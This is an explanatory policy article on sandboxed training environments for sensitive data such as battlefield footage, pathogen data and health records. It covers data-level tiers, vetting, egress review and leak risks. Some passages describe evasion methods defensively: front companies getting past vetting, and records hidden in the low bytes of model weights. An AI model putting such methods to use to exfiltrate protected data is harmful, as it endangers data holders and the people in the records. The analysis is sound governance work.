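# Sandboxed access to sensitive datasets as a proliferation control

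## What sandboxed data access is and which risks it addresses

Sandboxed data access lets outsiders train AI models on an organisation's sensitive data without receiving a copy. The data holder, which may be a government, institute or company, keeps the dataset and sets the terms of access. The outside developer, a firm or research group that does not own the data, brings its software to an isolated training environment, or sandbox. This is a computing system where a model can learn from data that users cannot download. Anything the developer wants to take out, including the trained model, must first pass a check called the egress review.

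Ukraine's government lets companies train models on battlefield footage through a platform named Avengers Labs. Officials promise training "without direct access to sensitive databases" and expect faster progress on autonomous weapons in return, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. The footage is free, but companies must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army, according to a New York Times report relayed in Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. In biology, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design for data that could help a model design more dangerous viruses. The paper borrows the design from health research, where approved users already run their code where patient records are kept. In both fields the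 worry is proliferation, the spread of dangerous data, models or know-how to actors who should not have them.

A stricter form of sandboxed access keeps the trained model inside along with the data. All of Us, a health research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, lets researchers build a model in its sandbox but not remove it, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Ukraine's platform also forbids downloads of the data, but it lets models leave. The armed forces already use three products that companies built with the platform, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

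### How a model learns from labelled frames

The dataset for a detector model that finds tanks in drone footage is a collection of still frames, each labeled with what it shows and where. Avengers Labs holds more than 5 million such frames, with labels for tanks, artillery, infantry and several kinds of aircraft. These frames are a prepared copy, separate from the core database of the data holder's original records, which the developer never needs to access.

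To a computer, a frame is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The model multiplies those numbers by numbers of its own, the weights, and combines the results into a probability that the frame shows a tank. Shrink the frame to two pixels, with brightness 1 and 0.5, and give the model two weights, both starting at zero. The weighted sum is 0, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), turns into a probability of 0.5. The model is undecided. The label marks a tank, so the right answer was 1 and the error is 0.5. The training program now corrects each weight:

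new weight = old weight + step size × error × brightness of that pixel

With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.25 and 0.125, a change called a model update. The same frame now gives a sum of 0.3125 and a probability of about 0.58, slightly closer to the correct answer. A real detector has millions of weights in many layers and a more complex rule for correcting them, but training still repeats the same steps of predicting, comparing and adjusting over the whole dataset many times. Training produces a final set of weights, and anyone who has those weights and the model's design can run the detector without having any of the frames.

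Developers then test the detector on labelled frames that they held back from training, and summarise its performance in numbers called metrics. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test frames show a tank. The detector marks 147 frames and is right about 140 of them, so it has found 70% of the tanks, missed 60 and raised 7 false alarms. In the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, officials claim that their own detection system also finds 70% of all enemy targets. Fakti.bg reports that the head of a company that used the platform claims a rate of false signals below 5%. That could mean 5% of the marks, as in the example, or 5% of the frames with no tank in them. On the second reading, the detector in the example could raise nearly 40 false alarms instead of 7. Both claims also come from people with a stake in the product.

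### Four things that can spread

Four things can leak from a sandbox: the records, the secrets in them, the capability a model learns, and the engineering know-how people pick up as they work.

The records are the frames, gene sequences or patient files themselves. They are valuable in bulk because a rival who obtains the whole dataset can train any model on it, including models the data holder would never have approved.

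Secrets are a different matter, since a single frame may give one away. A picture of a tank also shows a tree line, the weather, the height at which the drone flew and perhaps a soldier's face. It is often hard to share one piece of information without sharing others attached to it, which *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the bundling problem. Surveillance video is one of the paper's examples. Ukraine anonymises its footage and releases it after a delay to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). A delay protects places and people fairly well, because units move, but it probably does less to protect methods. Footage of how Ukrainian crews approach a target will still be revealing months later, unless the crews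 have changed their habits.

A model's capability, meaning what it can do once trained, depends heavily on its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues collect early evidence of this from biology. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, had a similar gap until researchers trained it further on viruses that infect humans. It then got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. A model trained on sensitive data can therefore give its users a dangerous capability even if no records leave the sandbox.

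People who train models keep the know-how they gain. Engineers who train a detector, for example, learn which labels help, how many night-time frames they need and which designs waste time. The same is true of the more than 150 developers who, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026), joined Brave1 Dataroom, a Ukrainian platform for models that counter aerial threats, and trained almost 400 models there.

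Of the items in this list, a ban on downloads directly controls only the records. It makes secrets harder to extract because users cannot study the footage at leisure on a private machine, but anyone who can view frames on a screen can still remember or photograph them. It does not stop capability from spreading if users may export the model, and it does nothing to contain know-how. A data holder can therefore keep all the records in and still fail to keep the capability out of the wrong hands.

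### Why nobody can recall a copy

The basic reason to restrict downloads is what Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. Once a data holder shares a piece of information, the recipient controls its use. Law and reputation may still restrain the recipient, but no technical limit does.

For example, from 2012 UK Biobank, a British store of health data from half a million volunteers, let approved researchers download data stripped of names and other identifying details if they promised to delete it when their project ended. It made a sandbox the default only in 2024. In April 2026 it found three listings on a Chinese marketplace that appeared to offer its data for sale. Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, took them down, and UK Biobank (2026) believes that nobody bought anything, but removing the listings did not delete the files behind them. UK Biobank depends largely on the institutions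 involved for proof of deletion, and its oversight committee acknowledges "limited opportunity for independent verification". The committee now wants older downloads removed "as far as possible", with audits of a sample chosen by risk. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says the data "have been leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year".

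This was a privacy failure, and the thieves were not training weapons, but battlefield footage would pose the same difficulty, and its recipients would be less likely to cooperate. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that oversight must continue after a data holder grants access, because the harm came from data being passed on. That is sensible, but oversight works far better inside a sandbox, where the data holder can watch, than after the data has been copied to someone else's computer. Contracts are limited in the same way. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) explains that a data use agreement sets out when the data holder may revoke access and gives it grounds to sue. Revoking access prevents further downloads but does not remove copies that have already been made.

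Weights are also a file. When a model leaves the sandbox, the copy problem leaves with it.

### Control of data, models and computing power

A government can try to slow the spread of a dangerous capability by controlling data, models or computing power. Data controls apply before training and limit who may learn from the records. Model controls apply after training. The owner can guard the weights, keep the model on its own servers and answer queries only from approved users, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Computing controls restrict the chips and data centres needed for training, regardless of the data used.

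Bloomfield and colleagues favour controlling data in biology because, they argue, computing power and coding skill are now widely available, whereas good biological data remain expensive and take expertise to produce. Controls on models also have weaknesses. Biological models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends on controls outside the model, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Hosting the model on a guarded server works only while the weights remain private.

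The main objection comes from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, which argues that risky data are hard to define. Researchers cannot tell in advance which data points to remove to prevent a dangerous prediction and keep a useful one, so they would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would greatly hinder research. This objection is strongest against deleting data. A sandbox keeps the data available to approved users, so restricting too much adds expense and delay but does not prevent the research. Somebody still has to decide which data to restrict, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe their own attempt, a scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels, as preliminary.

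A sandbox can also control access to models trained on the data. For the most hazardous pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would bar developers from exporting the raw weights. The drawback is that the developer either doesn't get the model or can use it only as a service on someone else's machine.

### Who might defeat the arrangement

Whether a safeguard is any good depends on whom it is supposed to stop. Five adversaries matter for sandboxed access.

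A dishonest developer has authorized access but wants more than the terms allow. This category also includes anyone who borrows an authorized developer's login. In two of the three UK Biobank listings, the hospitals concerned blamed a postgraduate and a temporary employee, respectively, who they said were not registered on the project and had used a registered researcher's account. Vetting the registered researchers would not have caught either person.

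Accidental leaks by careless developers are the easiest for a sandbox to prevent, because developers have no local copy to upload by mistake. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that researchers accidentally uploaded UK Biobank datasets to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so often that the institution issued at least 80 legal takedown notices.

An insider at the data holder can reach the core database without going through the sandbox. Extra supervision is only a partial remedy because, as Trask and colleagues point out, each overseer is another well-informed party who could misuse the information and who must also be supervised.

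The cloud operator runs the machines. 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*, citing the New York Times, reports that Ukraine's database is stored on encrypted cloud infrastructure outside the country. If so, the data holder depends on a company abroad, and encrypting stored files does not by itself hide them from the machine that must decrypt them for training. The data holder may also depend on the operator for records of how the data was used. UK Biobank had to get its activity logs from its platform provider, and it warns that the logs may be incomplete.

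The last adversary is a hostile state that obtains the model later, without ever applying for access or using the sandbox. 24tv.ua reports that engineers load the finished detector into a drone's on-board computer. Drones crash behind enemy lines, where the enemy could recover the model. Ukraine screens applicant companies for ties to Russia, but that screening does not protect a model on a crashed drone.

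### Where leaks can occur

These adversaries have opportunities at different stages. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for life scientists who use shared computing clusters, warns that raw inputs, intermediate files, logs, checkpoints and trained models may all contain sensitive information. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. The table follows a dataset from the core database to the model's use in the field.

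| Stage | What happens | What may leak | Likeliest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The data holder's staff copy records from the core database, remove identifying details and add labels | Original records; secrets that the staff failed to remove; the labels | Insider |
| Training | The developer's code runs over the data and updates the weights | Pieces of records in temporary files and logs; checkpoints; model updates, if they travel between sites | Dishonest or careless developer; cloud operator |
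| Evaluation | The developer tests the model on frames held back from training | Facts about the hidden data, through detailed metrics; the model's weak spots | Dishonest developer; hostile state that obtains the results |
| Release | Results, and sometimes weights, pass the egress review and leave | Records disguised as results; training examples that the weights retain | Dishonest or careless developer |
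| Use | The model runs on a drone, a laboratory computer or a server | The weights, through theft or capture; the capability itself | Hostile state |

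## Which data are restricted and who is admitted

Before a sandbox opens, the data holder must decide which data to include and which outside developers may use them. The most developed plan for this comes from biology. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). In a companion paper published the same month, Bloomfield and colleagues describe what each level contains and how to protect it.

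### The five levels

A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it, so two datasets about the same virus can have different levels. The level names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, but the two scales are unrelated.

BDL-0 covers all biological data not assigned to a higher level, which is the vast majority. Anyone may download these data, and monitoring is optional.

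BDL-1 covers data that could teach a model the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). It is the first level that bars anonymous downloads. The data holder logs who downloads what and for what stated purpose, limits how much each user can download in a given time, and watches for unusual behaviour such as a sudden surge in downloads.

BDL-2 covers data on viruses from families that could cause pandemics among animals. A model could learn from these data which species a virus can infect, whether it might cross into humans, or how it escapes detection. Users must have their identity accredited and log in with a hardware key, a physical device that works alongside a password. The data holder also plants watermarks, hidden identifiers that help investigators trace a leaked copy to its source, although watermarks do not yet reliably survive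 editing. Users at BDL-1 and BDL-2 can still take copies of the data away.

BDL-3 is the first level that requires a secure computing environment. A model trained on data at this level could learn how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment. The data holder approves each user and each use, and the data stay inside a trusted research environment, the health researchers' term for a sandbox. The computation runs in protected hardware that hides the data even from system administrators. The data holder also scatters honeytokens among the real records. These are fake records that no legitimate project should need, and opening one sets off an alarm. Software also learns how each user types and moves the cursor so that it can detect impostors.

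BDL-4 covers data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than the known natural forms, in virus families that could cause a human pandemic. The data holder screens applicants in advance, uses facial recognition software on them and records where all data came from. The proposal also includes federated learning, in which data stay where they are and only model updates travel. Institutions would use it to train a shared detector of suspicious behaviour without pooling their raw data.

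Several of these safeguards are not ready. Most academic researchers lack the hardware for protected computation, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that using it to keep data hidden throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible". Recognising people by their typing takes months of observation per user, so this check is unavailable for new users, about whom the data holder knows least.

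The scale also depends on the assumption that a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genes alone. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues rank functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does, above plain genetic sequences. They acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus reproduces, from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, developers could obtain a BDL-3 capability from BDL-1 data, which they can download. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the levels.

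### Why restrict so little

The Science article proposes restricting only a narrow band of new data. This band is an estimated 1% of biological data, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with the co-author Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University. Each extra restriction has a drawback, because open data speed up discovery and let other scientists check results. Scientists already accept limits on access to patient records, and the article treats those limits as evidence that controlled access and good research can coexist, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026).

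A second argument concerns openly released models. Some developers leave virus data out of training to make a model safer to release. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out that if the omitted data are still on the web, somebody else can fine-tune the model on them, which means training the finished model a little further. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) likewise judges such filtering effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release more models openly if the most sensitive data were hard to get.

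The proposal does not restrict existing data. Judd (2026) explains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that US rules on the most dangerous pathogens govern possession of the organisms but do not cover their genetic sequences, many of which are already public. Data controls therefore cannot reduce what a model can learn today. Their value depends on future datasets being much more informative than the ones already online. That seems a reasonable assumption for functional data, which are expensive to produce, and a weaker one for sequences.

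Pannu wants the controls to stop small groups and lone actors, who can now download almost anything anonymously, and she expects even minor barriers to make a difference to them. She thinks states have little use for a pandemic virus because they could not aim it, and because vaccinating their own population first would be hard to hide. This reasoning does not apply to battlefield footage, where the likely adversary is a patient state with an intelligence service.

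At a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed using data controls to prevent harmful applications of AI, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. These researchers are often said to back the framework itself, and Newsmax reports that they published the Science article, which has twelve authors. Their endorsement is substantial support for the principle of data controls, but it offers little guidance on where the boundaries between the framework's five levels should fall.

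### Who classifies the data, and who hears appeals

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting any, ideally using a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

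These provisions respond to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Its committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, scientists have called some of their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Another complaint is that a funder should not police research it pays for. The new rules are also meant to cover private companies, because NIH rules usually bind only institutions that take its money.

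The BDL proposal also criticises earlier US policy for vague wording. Under that policy, scientists had to decide whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which left a lot to individual judgement. Yet the proposal's own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. The proposal acknowledges that the definitions need work and would have the Board replace them with objective rules that name the virus families, the properties measured and the quantity of data. Until those rules exist, two careful committees could put the same dataset on different levels.

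The Board would also revisit the levels regularly. "We're constantly surprised" by what AI can do, Pannu told Axios, and a restriction that makes sense now may turn out too loose or pointless in a few years.

Cost could undermine these controls, because a small laboratory that produces BDL-3 data could hardly afford to build a sandbox with enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs.

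### Controlling the tool instead of the data

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes controls on finished models rather than on data. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, and sorts tools into four risk levels. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at level 1. A large general model of genomes that nobody has tested in the laboratory might be at level 2, and a model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy might be at level 3. Level 4 is for tools such as a model trained on high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments.

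The checks on users depend on this level and on how they access the tool. Some users receive the full model, including its weights. Others send queries through an application programming interface (API) to a model that stays on the developer's server.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
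| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, access through an API lowers the requirement by one step because the developer can monitor use and keep the model's safeguards in place. An API also helps users who lack the computers or skill to run a model themselves. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. Anyone can query it, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

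A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution. A user who must also show a reason for access provides government identification or takes a call, and points to publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission. To verify a specific project, the developer reviews funding documents and may contact a colleague of the user who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello borrowed these steps from companies that make DNA to order, which often also require a biosafety officer's signature for risky orders.

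The two proposals depend on each other, because a competent outsider with enough computing power can rebuild a model from published code and training data, however carefully the developer guards the weights. Carter and Butchello therefore treat new experimental data as a reason to move a tool up a level. Their framework is less strict at the top, however. It would give a vetted user with a suitable project the full weights of a level 4 tool, under a licence that forbids sharing, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues would keep such weights inside the sandbox.

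Academic laboratories, which build many of these models, have little incentive to take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that such committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would give less credit for a managed release. The laboratory would also have to pay to host the model for years. Carter and Butchello expect trouble at institutions with little money or high staff turnover, and they want funders to offer cheap hosting to developers who follow the procedures.

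### The COVID-19 objection

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a later post on the same blog, raises the most practical objection to the data levels. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that early research could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

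In Science, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend expert panels that could lift restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. According to the blog post, this exception would be hardest to apply in the first weeks, when it matters most. In January 2020, a panel would have had to decide without knowing the virus's reach, possibly before its members had ever met.

The genome on its own would probably have been BDL-1 data, which researchers could download once they had identified themselves. Even if the controls had delayed access by a few days, that would have been a small part of the time needed to develop and distribute the vaccine. Designing it was quick, and Pannu says in her *Bioinfohazards* interview that clinical trials, regulatory approval and distribution took far longer.

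She also explains why the design went so fast, and her explanation supports the objection. Research on the earlier SARS virus had already shown which protein a vaccine should target. Detailed data of that sort would now go into a sandbox, and the companion paper's exemption for pathogens causing an outbreak may not cover their relatives. The main finding would presumably have been public anyway, since the levels restrict datasets and not conclusions. Approved laboratories would also have had the details. But many laboratories that wanted to help in early 2020 had never worked on such viruses, and they would have been at a disadvantage.

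The blog post proposes an exception that takes effect without a committee decision. For example, the rules could state in advance that restrictions on a new virus and its close relatives lapse automatically once health authorities confirm that the virus is spreading between people. A panel could reimpose the restrictions later, but only on data that researchers had not yet downloaded.

### How an applicant could get past vetting

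Vetting is better at establishing who people are than what they intend. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper presenting a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, lists this among the unsolved problems of allowing only verified scientists access, along with shared logins, faked identities and uneven oversight between institutions.

A front company could pass many of the checks that NTI suggests. At the lowest tier, a website may be enough to verify an unfamiliar institution. At the highest, the developer may call a colleague of the applicant, but a front company can supply one. Funding documents are harder to fake, but a state could fund a real company with real scientists. Ukraine's screening for ties to Russia has the same weakness, because a capable intelligence service would try to hide them.

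Stricter checks would exclude more front companies, but also more honest newcomers. A young laboratory in a poor country and a front company may both have a recent website, few publications and a plausible explanation. People interviewed by Carter and Butchello warned that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions, and asked for flexible criteria and human judgement. Such flexibility is fair to honest applicants, but it also makes it easier for dishonest ones to persuade reviewers to admit them. Carter and Butchello accept that the outcome ultimately depends on the good faith of whoever makes the decision.

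Research institutions could share responsibility for their users. *Know your scientist* adapts banks' anti-money-laundering rules: a research institution vouches for its users, software screens the AI tool's output, and the host monitors each user's behaviour over time. Vouching works well for a university with a reputation to protect but does little for a company whose owners can quickly close and replace it.

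Neither the safeguards attached to the data levels nor NTI's list of checks includes finding out who owns an approved company, or vetting it again after a sale. A hostile buyer could therefore acquire a company that passed vetting honestly, along with its logins and staff. A data holder could reduce this risk by requiring approved companies to report any change of owner and suspending their access until it has vetted the new one. This would protect data still in the sandbox, but the buyer would keep any model the company had already taken out. A licence that forbids sharing the model may not help, since a buyer who takes over the whole company could argue that the model was never shared.

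Staff move much more often than companies change hands. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for unusual downloads in the week before a user leaves an institution, and for logins from unexpected countries. They acknowledge that data holders do not yet know what normal use looks like, so false alarms are likely. Suppose a platform has 5,000 honest users and one thief, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the honest users each month. Its staff would investigate about 50 innocent people a month to find at most one thief. Such monitoring also misses the know-how a departing engineer takes along.

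A login also does not prove who is at the keyboard, as the borrowed accounts at UK Biobank showed. A researcher can lend a colleague a hardware key as easily as a password. Facial recognition would make access harder to share, but the proposed framework requires it only at BDL-4.

### Adoption and the Genesis Mission

As of late October 2026, no government or research funder appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels. In a neighbouring field, the British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces an organisation with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the announcement.

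A new US policy on dangerous life-science research requires institutions and agencies to assess the riskiest projects before the government funds them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*. The policy could reduce how much hazardous data publicly funded scientists produce, but assessing an experiment is different from deciding who may train a model on its results. The institutions that might make that decision have shrunk. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that the United States has stood down several biosecurity bodies, including central coordination at the White House.

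If Congress does not act, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the NIH could write a first version of the rules for the scientists it funds. These rules would not cover private companies, but they might still cover a good share of the sensitive data, since most of the data in the higher levels come from the United States, according to the episode summary in PodRocket's *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. Other countries would eventually have to adopt similar rules, or the work could move to wherever the rules are weakest.

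Meanwhile, the US government is trying to pool scientific data. The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in late 2025, aims to speed up discoveries by training AI systems on very large scientific datasets. Judd writes that federal agencies are already preparing biological data for it without coordinated rules on access. Pooling gives thieves a single target, and records that are harmless separately may together allow someone to work out properties of a pathogen. A committee that assigns levels one dataset at a time could therefore label every part BDL-1 and miss that the whole belongs at BDL-3.

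Genesis could also provide something close to the shared platform that Bloomfield and colleagues want for BDL-3 and BDL-4. Judd proposes that Congress pay the Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories with powerful computers, for a trial in which each agency keeps its own data and approved researchers analyse sensitive records where they are stored. The trial would copy the health programme All of Us, where anyone who accepts the terms can see summary data, but only trained researchers from verified institutions can work on individual records. Judd also wants every dataset to carry a standard description with an entry for biosecurity risk. A Biosecurity Data Level would fit in that entry.

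None of this is law yet. In 2025, a national commission on biotechnology recommended a single access point for federally funded biological data, but Congress has not created one. If agencies pool their data before classifying them, they will have to track down every copy people have already made.

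## How an isolated training environment works

Once a data holder admits an outside developer, the steps are much the same everywhere, from copying the data to deleting them. Health research has done such work the longest. British researchers judge its trusted research environments by the Five Safes, a checklist developed from a model that the UK Office for National Statistics published in 2003.

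The five questions are whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the data holder can trust the people, whether the computing setting stops them from taking records away, how much the data could reveal about anyone, and whether the outputs could identify someone. A strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another, so a data holder may show detailed records to people it trusts if it also checks their outputs closely.

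The checklist's weakness is that a data holder can answer it with a promise. UK Biobank counted a contract with security requirements as its safe setting, and its review of researchers' publications as its check on outputs. But a finished paper doesn't show which files the researchers took away to write it.

### Preparing the data and the code

A university team might want to train a model to predict heart attacks from the health records of 500,000 volunteers. Only a few of the data holder's staff can open the core database. They copy the columns the project needs and remove names, addresses and other direct identifiers. Only this reduced copy enters the sandbox.

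Reducing the data takes judgement. UK Biobank withholds rare occupations and unedited free text, blurs faces in brain scans, and gives home locations only to the nearest square kilometre, or to a ten-kilometre square where few people live. A project can have either the grid square or the statistical district, but not both, because the overlap at a border could narrow down where someone lives. Skipping this step makes every later leak more damaging. A well-prepared copy can also help investigators trace a leak. When UK Biobank data appeared for sale in April 2026, its analysts used the pseudonymous identifiers in a seller's screenshot to work out which project had received them.

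Meanwhile, the team writes its training program outside the sandbox using dummy data, invented records with the same columns and formats as the real ones. This work involves no sensitive data, so anyone may look at it. The team can find most of its programming mistakes this way, but it cannot learn whether the model works, because the invented records don't reproduce the real link between, for example, blood pressure and heart attacks. It will also miss oddities in the real data, such as a clinic that recorded weight in pounds. Without dummy data, the team has to debug on real records, which means somebody has to look at them, and error messages often print the record that caused the crash.

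The team then sends in its program, the ready-made software it relies on, and often a model already trained on other data. The data holder's reviewer looks for instructions that don't belong in a training run, such as one that copies records into a results file. No reviewer can read every line of a large software library, so a data holder may offer a set of approved packages instead. Incoming data also need checking, because a team that brought in a list of local patients with names, ages and diagnoses could match it against the reduced copy and restore the names. UK Biobank's oversight committee wants the platform's new controls to cover what researchers bring in as well as what they take out.

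### Training and logging

During training, nothing should enter or leave the sandbox. It has no internet connection, so the program cannot send records to an outside server, whether by its author's design or through a software tool that reports usage data by default. Everything the program needs must already be inside, which is inconvenient because modern training programs often fetch components while they run. The team sees measures of the model's progress, such as its error. The cloud operator may be able to see more, although trusted execution environments, which are protected regions of a processor, can reduce that risk.

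The sandbox also records who logged in, which program ran, which files it opened and what anyone exported. Usually only the data holder and the operator can read these logs. Without them, the data holder would struggle to trace a leak or prove that a user broke the rules. But logs mostly help afterwards. UK Biobank's platform provider sent alerts about suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after the event.

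### Looking at records or only sending code

The biggest difference between sandboxes is whether the developer can see the records. In the more familiar design, the developer logs in to a remote desktop, which displays the screen of a computer in the data centre. The developer can open tables, draw charts and try out ideas, which suits exploratory research, and can examine the cases that a model got wrong. The system blocks downloads and copying to the developer's own machine, but the developer can still photograph the screen.

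Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built OpenSAFELY in 2020 to study COVID-19 without seeing individual patient records. Researchers write their code on dummy data and publish it. The system then runs the code in the data centres of the companies that already store the records of English general practitioners. Researchers see only summary results, which trained checkers review before release, and a public log lists the jobs that have run. The system was fast enough to use in an emergency, and by July 2020 researchers had used it to publish an analysis of who was dying of COVID-19 among 17 million adults.

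This design removes the temptation to browse and makes a borrowed login much less useful. It still needs an egress review, since code can copy a record into a results file without anyone seeing the record. It also suits tables better than images. A developer who cannot look at the frames that a tank detector got wrong will find it hard to tell whether the model or the label is wrong. The data holder's staff could describe the errors, but that would take a lot of their time.

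A sandbox that lets researchers see the records can still lack the tools they need to work on images. Imaging groups abroad raised this objection when UK Biobank told researchers to move to its platform in 2024. UK Biobank then created an exemption process, and about 200 institutions are now exempt from its ban on downloads. A data holder that builds a sandbox without asking developers what they need may end up giving out copies of the data.

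### Why a model is harder to check than a table

When training ends, the team asks to take out its results. The egress review has well-tested rules for tables and charts. Suppose a table shows that three volunteers under 40 in one district had heart attacks. The checker hides that number because a neighbour could recognise someone in so small a group. But if the table still gives a total of 1,003 and the other cells add up to 1,000, a reader can recover the hidden number by subtracting. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to leave hidden counts out of their totals and to round figures to a multiple of at least five. A checker can apply such rules by hand because a table contains perhaps a few dozen numbers, each with a plain meaning.

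Nobody can tell by looking at a model's weights whether they reveal information about a patient, and a modest model has 10 million of them. The file is also large enough to hide a dataset. Computers commonly store each weight in four bytes, and a dishonest developer could overwrite the last byte of every weight without changing any weight by more than about 0.003%, so the model would perform as before. The overwritten bytes would hold 10 megabytes, or 20 bytes for each of the 500,000 volunteers, which is enough for an age, a sex and several coded diagnoses.

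The checker can defeat this trick by rounding every weight, which usually has little effect on performance. Rounding does not help with memorisation, where a model retains particular training examples without anyone acting dishonestly. UK Biobank's committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on its data to reproduce participants' records, and it wants a faster review of the problem.

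In 2022, GRAIMATTER, a project led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations to help checkers handle the release of trained models from trusted research environments. It asks teams to say at the start if they will want to export a model, so that the data holder can plan the tests and licence terms. It also warns that some kinds of model store the training records themselves. A k-nearest-neighbours model, for example, predicts a patient's outcome by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so exporting the model also exports the patient records.

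SACRO-ML, a free software package, helps with the tests. During training, it can warn the team about settings that make a model more likely to retain individual records. It can also attack the finished model and write a report for the checker. In one such attack, the software runs the model on records from the training data and on records the model has never seen, then tries to tell the two groups apart. If the groups are the same size, guessing correctly half the time is no better than chance. But if the model is 99% confident about people in the training data and 80% confident about everyone else, an outsider could work out whether a particular person was in the dataset. This would matter much more for a study of HIV patients than for a general health study, because being in the dataset would reveal that the person has HIV.

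Passing these privacy tests shows only that the attempted attacks failed. An attack that uses only the model's answers would miss records hidden in the last digits of its weights. Most importantly, the tests do not measure how dangerous the model itself is.

### Release and deletion

After approval, the results or the model leave the sandbox under a licence that sets who may see them. Without a licence, the data holder has no agreed terms to enforce later. After the release, the data holder closes the workspace and deletes the reduced copy, the temporary files and the checkpoints. It keeps the logs, and usually the code, in case it has to investigate a leak or another team wants to repeat the work. If nobody deletes the workspace, sensitive copies accumulate and stay accessible through the accounts of people who may have changed jobs.

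One of the strongest practical arguments for a sandbox is that the data holder can delete the data without asking anyone. Under its old system, UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data. By June 2026, about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies, although their agreements had expired. Some researchers remain barred because they have not removed participants' data from their private code repositories, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*.

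### What European law requires

The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, makes much of this routine a legal requirement. Its rules on using health records for research mostly apply from March 2029. The permitted purposes include training and testing AI systems. The public bodies that grant access must provide the records through a secure processing environment, the regulation's term for a sandbox.

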